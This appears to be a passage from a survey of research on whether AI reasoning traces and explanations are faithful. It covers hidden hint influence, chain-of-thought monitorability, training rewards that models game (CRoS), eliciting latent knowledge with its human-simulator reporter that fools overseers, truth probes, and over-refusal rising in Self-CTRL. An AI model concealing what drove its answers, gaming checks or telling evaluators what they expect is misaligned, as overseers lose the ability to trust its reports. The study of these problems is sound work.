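### Whether the trace and the answer share the same concepts

That month, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it answers after writing a reasoning trace. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature tends to match something recognisable, such as academic vocabulary or Chinese place names.

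They ran five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. For each question, they found the features that were active at the answer both with and without the trace. They measured the overlap in three ways, then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

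Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

Overlap was generally high but was a poor indicator of causes. Among the examples with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Removing the same number of other active features at random hardly changed the answer's probability, so the shared features did matter. The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a result from a single layer could be misleading.

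These results are weaker evidence about the written steps. The question could activate the same concepts in both runs, as in the second causal graph for the pens. The researchers also removed features rather than changing any step, and they used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the trace, which excludes cases where the trace changed the answer. The study does show that a trace can omit something important, because some features with a large effect matched nothing in it.

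### What would count against a claim about self-explanation

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) tested explanations that models write after answering. To each of 2,116 reasoning questions, the study added a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 6.4% of the time.

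Even if a model's explanation doesn't mention the expert, it could still depend internally on the expert's opinion. Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence for this dependence, and Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control that could show the evidence was misleading.

| Evidence | Less interesting reason for it | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the model carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for any text | Random parts of the same kind and layer | The chosen parts had 1.85 times the effect of random ones, short of the required 2 |
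| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option | Almost the same change (0.194 and 0.189) |
| A pattern in the activations reveals the expert's choice, and removing it changes the explanation | Removing a similar pattern would do the same | A pattern fitted after scrambling the labels | In Llama 3.2 3B, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |

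In the third and most instructive result, the pattern predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, and removing it had more effect than removing a random pattern of similar shape. Only the comparison with scrambled labels showed that most of this effect was unrelated to which option the expert had chosen. The effect was also tiny, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice itself.

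A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure. But the real edit was about three times the size of the scrambled edit and about twelve times the size of the random one, so its size might explain the result. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes.

Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations are independent of the expert's opinion, because failing a control shows only that the tested link is unproved. The opinion may still have influenced the explanations in a way that nobody tested.

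The same controls are useful for reasoning traces. In the pens example, activations from a run with 9 pens per box should change the answer to 54. If they also change it to 48, the patch isn't transferring the number of pens. The tester should also check that the compared edits are similar in size.

### Whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. A revised version (Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful trace: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the trace must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. The revised version relaxes the last requirement because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

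In one of their examples, which resembles an answer that stays at 42, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using remembered sums of numbers about that size. When asked how it did this, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

They argue more broadly that a model computes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single line of text, so the trace can show at most part of the computation. The model can also reach the same answer by several internal routes, so deleting a written step may not change the answer.

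In a 2026 study, GPT-4o classified excerpts from 1,000 papers that used reasoning traces. It found that 21.7% of the papers built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces are faithful. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

Critics reply that this requirement is too strict. The research organisation METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of a story about how the model thinks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took traces that had failed to mention a hint, replaced them with three dots, and counted them as faithful if the answer changed. By that standard, a trace can omit one cause of the answer and still contain steps that the answer depended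 on.

The strongest reply concerns tasks that a model can't do without writing. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that unfaithful traces occur mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot repeated the work with 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely did this when using the hint required a calculation.

A model has a limited number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on these unwritten steps for the Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a related measure has grown slowly in models with public weights, but warn that new designs could make written reasoning much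 less useful for monitoring.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and they want researchers to check this for each task. The easiest first test is to ask for the answer without any steps. There is little reason to believe that two lines about pens produced the answer when the model can multiply six by seven without writing anything. If the model fails without the trace and succeeds with it, the trace probably helped produce the answer.

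Even then, the steps may not mean what they appear to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write meaningless filler solved problems they had previously failed, unlike the model Lanham and colleagues tested with dots. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. A model may need to write steps to reach the right answer even though the derivation in them is wrong.

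## Prompting, constraining and training models to meet the conditions

A shop that needs an explanation after every outage would rather have its model produce sound explanations than keep rejecting bad ones. It can state the conditions in the prompt, enforce them with an ordinary program that controls the model, or train the model to meet them.

| Place | What it guarantees | What it costs | How failure shows |
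|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing, since the model may ignore or misapply the instructions | A few extra prompts | Often it doesn't, because the answer still looks careful |
| Program | That the explanation obeys the program's rules, given the data it receives | Building the rules and a map of the system | As an "undecided" result, or not at all if a judgement or record is wrong |
| Training | Nothing about any single explanation | Thousands of scored examples and access to the model's parameters | As good scores on the trained check and poor ones on others |

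### Asking the opposite question

As Zhu and colleagues found with the students' sensor data, plain instructions help some models much more than others. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the model a more specific task. For a question about the order of two events, the method has three steps:

1. The model rewrites the question to ask about the opposite order.
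2. It answers the new question from the text.
3. It answers the original question, with the new question and its answer still in the conversation.

In their example, the original question is whether the astronaut Farkas went into space before the astronaut McBride. The counterfactual version changes "before" to "after". The article dates Farkas's flight to May 1980 and McBride's to October 1984, so the model should answer no to the new question and then yes to the original.

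The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 448 questions about events in short texts. The questions come in groups that differ only in wording such as "before" and "after".

| Model | Right answers | Groups with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 69.6% → 75.9% | 50.0% → 32.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.4% → 87.3% | 31.3% → 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.3% → 88.8% | 29.0% → 19.6% |
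| GPT-4o | 90.4% → 93.8% | 17.4% → 8.0% |

Kim and Hwang call the last column a measure of inconsistency, but it counts any group with at least one error. A model that got the order backwards and answered both questions accordingly would be counted as inconsistent, even though its answers agreed. The figures therefore show that the models made fewer mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes were contradictions.

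Other ways of using extra prompts can do almost as well. When GPT-4o reviewed and revised its own answers, it got 93.1% right, about three questions fewer than the new method. The new method had a clearer lead on stories where the reader has to infer unstated events (85.8% compared with 82.7%).

The method is a poor fit for the checkout case, where every record has a clock time and a program can sort the timestamps without error. On a test of comparing dates, the smaller Llama model was right 74.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 67.3% with the counterfactual question. Adding more counterfactual questions doesn't help, since one worked better than three, five or seven.

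If the model answers the counterfactual question wrongly, it may repeat the mistake in its final answer, and the two answers will then agree.

### Letting a program run the investigation

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of explaining a computer system's failure between a model and an ordinary program. The program selects which part of the system to examine, fetches the records and stores the results. The model examines one part at a time and gives it one of four labels: healthy, symptom, origin or undecided. An origin is a part in which a change explains the failure.

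The program starts with the parts that raised alerts and follows a map of how the parts depend on one another. Whenever a part's label changes, the program sends the new label and the evidence for it to the neighbouring parts, and the model judges those parts again. The researchers adapted this step from belief propagation, Pearl's method for combining probabilities across a graph, but their messages contain labels and text instead of probabilities.

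In their example, requests pass from a website to a gateway, then to a processor and finally to a database. A flash sale brings extra traffic, the database runs out of memory, and the failure spreads back to the gateway, which raises an alert. The investigation goes as follows:

1. The gateway's calls to the processor are failing, so the model labels the gateway a symptom. The map lacked this connection, and the program adds it.
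2. The processor's calls to the database are timing out, so the processor is a symptom too.
3. The database has run out of memory, and the model labels it the origin.
4. The program returns to the database with traffic figures. Requests from the processor are 30% above normal, so the model changes the database's label to symptom.
5. That message sends the program back to the processor, where incoming traffic is up 25%, and then to the gateway, where it is up 20%.
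6. The website's logs show the flash sale, and the model labels the website the origin.

If the investigation had stopped at the third step, engineers would have restarted the database, and its memory would have filled again.

When the labels stop changing, the program names the root causes, which are all the origins that no other origin leads to. It also stops if it reaches a step limit, and it marks any part whose label keeps changing as undecided.

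The resulting graph can have arrows in both directions between the processor and the database, because traffic flowed one way and failures came back the other. As with the customers' retries, listing the earlier and later events separately removes the loop.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated failures, running it three times on each. They compared it with an agent that had more tools and alternated between reasoning and looking things up. The table gives F₁ scores for naming the root cause, first when one successful run out of three is enough and then when at least two are required.

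| Model | Ordinary agent, any run | Ordinary agent, two runs | With program, any run | With program, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |

The researchers report an average sevenfold gain on the stricter measure, but this is the average of four ratios, two of which are large because the ordinary agent scored close to zero. The average score roughly tripled, from 29 to 85, and Gemini's score rose by about a quarter. Some of the agreement between runs may come from a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable next word.

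Most of the improvement came from having the program direct the search. Without belief propagation, GPT-5.1 found the root cause in at least two runs in 82.9% of cases, compared with 88.6% for the full method, a difference of two cases out of 35. Belief propagation helped a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, more, raising its rate from 40.0% to about 66%.

Giving the model the same procedure as written instructions, without the program, worked badly. Gemini found the root cause in at least one run in 71.4% of cases, but never in two runs of the same case. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because independent runs with that success rate should succeed at least twice in about 27% of cases. Runs that broke down before giving an answer may partly explain it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can carry out a long procedure just because the prompt describes it.

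GPT-5.1 read more text under the program's control than as an ordinary agent (1.8 million tokens per run, compared with 0.8 million), while Gemini read less (3.4 million, compared with 5.4 million).

A program enforces its rules exactly, even when the data are wrong. If the shop's program rejected any cause with a later timestamp than its effect, it would reject the memory explanation because of the 14:11 alert, without allowing for the recording delay. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't ensure that each of the model's judgements is correct. They instruct the model to rule out a part as the origin if nothing in it has changed. But the origin might be a slow leak that had been there for months, and every run could then give the same wrong answer.

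### Training explanations to support only one answer

GPT-4 pointed to a hotel review's positive language both when it had to explain why the review was truthful and when it had to explain why the same review was deceptive. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use this case to argue that a faithful explanation has to support the model's answer more than the opposite one.

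Their measure is the change in the model's log-odds after it reads the explanation:

consistency = log(P(answer | review, explanation) / P(opposite | review, explanation)) − log(P(answer | review) / P(opposite | review))

Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the review is truthful. If an explanation raises this to 90%, the score is log 9 − log 4, or about 0.81. If the explanation lowers it to 60%, the score is about −0.98. An explanation that fits both answers equally well scores 0. Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent, so here an explanation would have to raise the chance from 80% to more than about 97%.

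In tests of three open models on hotel and product reviews, 62% of explanations scored below zero for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral.

These rates may overstate the problem. The researchers had first trained the models to classify reviews accurately, with F₁ scores of 93% to 94%. If adding the explanation lowers such a model's confidence only from 99.9% to 99%, the score is −2.3. Any added text could cause this drop, because the classification training didn't include explanations. Comparing each explanation with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of adding text.

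The training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one text to another. For the hotel reviews, the researchers:

1. had the model write 80 explanations of its verdict on each review;
2. scored them all for consistency;
3. paired explanations from the top tenth with explanations from the bottom tenth;
4. trained the model to make the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

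For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(0.1 × [log(P_new(better) / P_old(better)) − log(P_new(worse) / P_old(worse))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and "old" refers to the model before this training. Comparing the new model with the old one discourages it from drifting too far.

Consistency scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero because even the best explanations it had written for the training pairs averaged −2.1. This kind of training can make a model's better explanations more common, but it can't easily teach the model to write a kind of explanation it never produces.

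Higher consistency scores alone wouldn't show that the explanations had become more faithful, so Zhao and Daumé also trained a second model, the student, on 10 or 20 reviews with the first model's verdicts and explanations. They then tested whether the student could predict the first model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing explanations for them.

| Reviews | Model | Verdicts only | Explanations before training | Explanations after training |
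|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels | Llama 2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels | Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products | Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products | Llama 2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products | Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The student's F₁ score improved in all six cases, which is better evidence than the consistency scores. But the first model's verdicts were nearly always right, so an explanation that accurately described deceptive reviews would help the student even if the first model had used other clues.

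### When one measure improves and another doesn't

Admoni and colleagues used the same kind of training to make explanations depend on the same question words as the answers do. They estimated each word's influence with LIME, which hides random words, as CC-SHAP does, but runs faster. For each question, they then paired the explanation whose ranking of words by influence best matched the answer's with the one that matched it worst.

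With Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The correlation for the worst of five explanations rose 57%, from 0.05 to 0.08, but remained close to zero. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11, so the comparison with bad explanations seems to matter.

The improvements mostly disappeared when the researchers instead measured influence using the model's gradients, which show how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. The two methods picked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

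Admoni and colleagues doubt that the training exploited quirks of LIME, because a second measure of similarity also improved. But that measure used the same LIME estimates, so an error in them could have affected both measures. The gradient test is more independent.

A check can also reward explanations that are too vague to be useful. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when its description of how it handled sensitive requests matched its responses. Without further constraints, the model tended to settle on the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response. The researchers therefore required it to specify what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also had several judges with conflicting ethical views score each match, since such judges tend to disagree about vague rules.

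For the final test, a different model read the descriptions and wrote new requests that Llama 3.1 8B should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards, while still accepting almost all the requests that it would accept according to its description.

Pres and colleagues also trained the model's responses to match the description, which they left unchanged. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Both kinds of training can produce the same agreement between description and responses, but only training the description helps people learn more about how the model already behaves.

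### Rewarding steps that the answer depends on

Lanham and colleagues tested reasoning traces by cutting them short or adding mistakes. A developer could turn either test into a training reward that is higher when changing a model's steps changes its answer. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B and found that the model learned to score well without reasoning better.

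With the reward based on cutting traces short, traces averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 when the model was rewarded only for correct answers. Only 27% of the shorter traces explicitly derived the final answer. A model that writes little of use has to guess, and its guess changes easily when part of the trace is missing. With the reward based on adding mistakes, the model corrected itself less often, which makes an inserted mistake more likely to affect the answer.

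Yu and colleagues proposed shuffling the steps instead, which leaves the content of each step intact:

score = log P(answer | steps in order) − average log P(answer | shuffled steps)

The model received this reward only when its answer was correct. The table compares the rewards on five kinds of puzzle that the model had not trained on, and on questions with planted hints.

| Reward | Right answers | Followed hints | Acknowledged hints |
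|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| Plus cutting short | 34.2% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Plus adding mistakes | 43.0% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Plus shuffling | 46.8% | 21.8% | 34.0% |

The model trained with the shuffling reward was the most accurate and acknowledged hints most often, but it followed hints twice as often as before training. If both rates apply to the same questions, the share of answers that followed a hint without acknowledging it rose from about 8.5% to 14.4%. The model also became less likely to decline questions it should not have answered.

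Shuffling can also give a low score to a model that relies on its steps, if those steps can come in any order, such as separate sums that a later line adds together. The probabilities come from a copy of the model made before training, so the score measures how much the order matters to that copy. The trained model may use its steps differently.

Other rewards depend on whether the reasoning steps are right. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes one that multiplies the answer's score by a score for how well the steps match a reference solution. A lucky guess then earns no bonus for reasoning, and good steps with a wrong answer earn little. Rewarding only the form of the reasoning isn't enough. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) scores whether reasoning has a sound causal structure, but choosing among several answers by that score was no more accurate than choosing at random. *Deep Reinforcement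 Learning* (2026) warns that if the grader can't tell valid steps from merely plausible ones, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Holding back some of the checks

A check is useful as evidence only if false explanations fail it more often than true ones. Suppose half of a model's explanations are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. An explanation that passes then has a 75% chance of being true:

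0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

Suppose the developer rewards the model for passing, and it learns to write false explanations that pass 90% of the time. The overall pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, but the chance that a passing explanation is true falls to 50%, the same as if nobody had checked. The pass rate could also rise because training made more of the explanations true, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't show that the explanations have improved.

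The same problem affects prompts and programs. If a program removes every cause that comes too late to have produced the effect, every remaining explanation will pass the time-order test, including the false ones. If a prompt tells the model to compare its answers to opposite questions, agreement between them no longer provides independent support. Prompting has the advantage that the shop can ask again in a new conversation without the extra question, whereas training changes all the model's later answers.

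The shop should therefore decide in advance which checks will help produce explanations and which will only test them. It might build time order and the dependency map into its program, and hold back the physical calculations and the experiments on a test copy. A held-back check should use different data or a different judge from those used in training, because two scores based on the same estimates can share the same error.

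A held-back check also becomes less reliable each time it is used to choose between versions. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on 50 past outages, and each prompt finds the cause 70% of the time in the long run. The best score will probably be about 82%, just by luck. The shop would have to test the winning prompt on outages it didn't use for the choice to find out that the prompt is no better than the rest.

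Experiments on the system are the most valuable checks to hold back, because better wording can't change their results. For example, a more convincing explanation doesn't affect whether restoring the old setting speeds up the database.

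## Why an explanation can pass every check and still be false

A good detective novel would pass most of the tests an investigator could apply to it, even though none of it happened. The murderer buys the poison before using it, the poison kills as real poison does, the witnesses' statements fit together, and the solution accounts for the death. A false explanation of a real event can pass the same tests and also match every record.

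### Two accounts that no trial can separate

Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to take a drug or go without it. Within a month, 90% of those who take it recover, compared with 50% of the others. A woman outside the trial then takes the drug and recovers. Her doctor explains her recovery by saying that she would still be ill without the drug.

Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers. The explanation that the drug caused her recovery does well on every test. She took the drug before she recovered. A randomized trial shows that the drug causes recoveries, other hospitals have had the same results, biologists know how the drug works, and her medical notes confirm that she took it. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 90%, which gives an explanation score of about 0.85. But half of all patients would recover without the drug, and she may be one of them.

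The trial doesn't even show how likely that is. Here are two accounts of what the drug does to 100 patients:

| Type of patient | If the drug harms nobody | If the drug harms some |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 40 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Does not recover either way | 10 | 0 |

Both accounts predict 90 recoveries with the drug and 50 without it. If the drug harms nobody, 40 of the 90 patients who recover with it (44%) would not have recovered without it, so the doctor's explanation is probably false. If the drug harms ten patients, the number is 50 of the 90 (56%), and the explanation is probably true.

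A larger trial would only measure the 90% and the 50% more precisely, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Other evidence could help, such as a blood test that identifies people who would recover without the drug. Without such evidence, we can conclude only that the doctor has between a 44% and a 56% chance of being right.

### The diamond and the camera

Unlike the doctor, a model might have the evidence that would settle the matter and still give a false explanation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses the problem of getting such information out of a model, which it calls ELK.

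"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose results look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Under one of these, a thief might put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond, then take the real one.

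To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer.

This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters get every answer right. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

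When the thief puts up the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. A careful viewer would agree that the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the room.

Harder training cases help only up to a point. For example, one person could plan a trick, such as exploiting a flaw in the camera's software, and label the result for the reporter. But a simulator that considers every trick a person could think of would also get these cases right, and it would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

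### Checking the reporter's answers against one another

Consistency checks looked like a way to tell these reporters apart. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the thief's screen later rips in only one of them. A human simulator would report a theft only in the plan where the rip reveals it, and a person comparing the two answers might become suspicious. With enough comparisons, keeping false answers consistent could take more computation than translating what the predictor represents. A training penalty on computation would then favour the honest reporter.

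As a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent under the checks people can apply. They suspect that such answers always exist. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but in practice people also rely on assumptions, such as that simple theories that have worked before will keep working. Finding these answers might also take little computation, because the amount depends mostly on how people understand the world, while translating what the predictor knows can take more computation as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

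The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ones, with counterexamples.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answers about a safe diamond and a stolen one if the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a random number to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers would vary, and each story would be complete and possible but unrelated to what had happened in the vault.

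Another idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises the screen a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report nine thefts and then suddenly a safe diamond. However, the predictor might store its information as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small internal change but a large change in the facts. An honest reporter's answers would then also change abruptly.

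A more elaborate proposal rewarded a reporter for answers that helped another AI system with a task, and added consistency checks to stop the reporter from making things up. The reporter could still pass coded information to the other system by inventing details that the checks don't constrain, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even an unlikely case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that these checks don't guarantee honest answers, but they don't show how often a reporter trained with them would give misleading ones.

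### Answers that are true under the wrong interpretation

Even a reporter that only translates could translate wrongly. It needs a kind of dictionary that links each word to something inside the predictor, and the only evidence for that dictionary is the answers people gave in training. Many dictionaries could make those answers true. In the vault, one internal number might track whether the diamond is in the room, and a second might track whether the camera shows a diamond. If the two always agree in training, linking "the diamond is in the room" to the second number also makes every training answer true.

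The logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") contains no contradiction, then every sentence in it is true of some collection of objects. Those objects can be numbers, even if the sentences were meant to be about diamonds. A consistent set of answers is therefore always true of something, but not necessarily of the vault.

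The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor contains a suitable set of objects, or that training would find it. Studying how the predictor uses its internal numbers can also rule out some dictionaries. For example, the number that tracks the diamond should normally influence the one that tracks the picture, not the other way around.

### Looking inside a model for a feature that behaves like truth

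Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without using any human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
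3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the added word itself gives nothing away.
4. Train a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", while keeping this loss low:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. A probe that swaps true and false has the same loss as a correct one, so somebody still has to decide which of its answers means "true".

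Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the same rule. Let h be 1 if a question mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

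(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The probe gets a perfect score even though it detects only dogs. The proof allows probes of any kind, but the probes used in practice are simple and can't represent every feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each question, the probes often learned to detect which word was there. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, they often learned Alice's opinion. Mistaking what a character believes for what the model represents as true is the same problem as confusing the two reporters in the vault.

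*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that this method and a related one also failed to generalise in basic ways. Adding some human labels has worked better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". On those prompts, the models' answers separated true from false much less well. The best probe recovered 89% of that lost ability from the models' activations, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

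It is encouraging that the probe found correct answers that the models did not give. But the researchers had trained the models to answer correctly when Bob was absent, so representing the correct answers was useful during training. A model that never needed to represent the truth about a question might not contain anything for a probe to find.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra points for an AI system's decisions and for the score it receives. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system knows the variable's value when it decides.

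In the paper's example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in the reports, but neither the system nor its developers observe sunshine directly. The developers can score answers about temperature against the reports, but they have no way to score answers about sunshine against the facts, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

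An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable:

P_system(Y = answer | what it observes) ≥ P_system(Y = any other value | what it observes)

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a system with enough capability and information is honest if and only if it is truthful. People may therefore reward true answers and expect the system to be honest.

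Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, without making any mistakes, to train a system that checks computer code. A system that reports its own judgement and one that predicts the engineer's verdict can both match all 1,000 labels. But given 100 new programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to see, the first reports the faults while the second approves every program.

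According to the main theorem, training may produce a system of this other kind, called an evaluation simulator, if the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training cases and the training doesn't favour one optimal system over another. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, every system with the best possible score is a simulator. With 30 wrong labels, for example, an honest system that judges every program correctly scores 970, while the simulator scores 1,000.

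The title overstates the theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour can't *guarantee* honesty, but they don't show how often it produces honest systems. The theorem also doesn't cover training that examines systems' internal workings to choose between those that score equally well. It assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and it deals with questions about facts, not causes.

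### Separating facts from what people say

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a model whose training makes it honest. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines the design. People would give the model a statement, and it would return the probability that the statement is true.

In its training data, measurements, the results of running programs and proved theorems would appear as facts, and almost everything else would appear as a record that somebody said it. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person wrote this at a certain time, which is true even though the Earth isn't flat.

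The model would have to explain these records by hidden causes, each written as a statement in ordinary language and given a probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that whenever somebody makes a claim, one of the candidate causes is that the claim is true. Others might be the speaker's motives or an earlier source.

To see why this might help, suppose ten of the shop's engineers write that a memory leak caused the checkout failure, and each is twice as likely to write this if it is true than if it is false. If they judged independently, the odds in favour of the leak would rise from even to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten were repeating a message from a manager whose judgement is no better than theirs, the odds would be only 2 to 1. A model trained to imitate the engineers would attribute the failure to the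 leak in both cases, while a model trained to explain what they wrote could also take the manager's message into account.

One part of the system, the Explainer, would propose hidden causes, and another, the Predictor, would estimate their probabilities. The causal models would also have to respect time order. The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a set of starting beliefs becomes after correctly taking all the data into account:

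P_target(statement) = P_start(statement | data)

If two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the model to average over them. For the woman who took the drug, a model that gave the two accounts equal weight would assign the doctor's explanation a probability of 50%. Reporting that probability is more honest than stating either account with confidence.

### The argument for honesty and its assumptions

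Bengio and colleagues call a model honest if its answers depend only on its starting beliefs, its data and the causal models it can represent, and not on the effects those answers will have. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, developers would never reward or select a model for the effects of its answers, a condition called consequence-invariance. The model could still predict those effects if asked.

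The argument for accuracy is that, with enough computation, the model should very rarely give a high probability where the posterior is lower, such as above 95% where the posterior is below 90%. But the posterior can itself be wrong if the data are poor.

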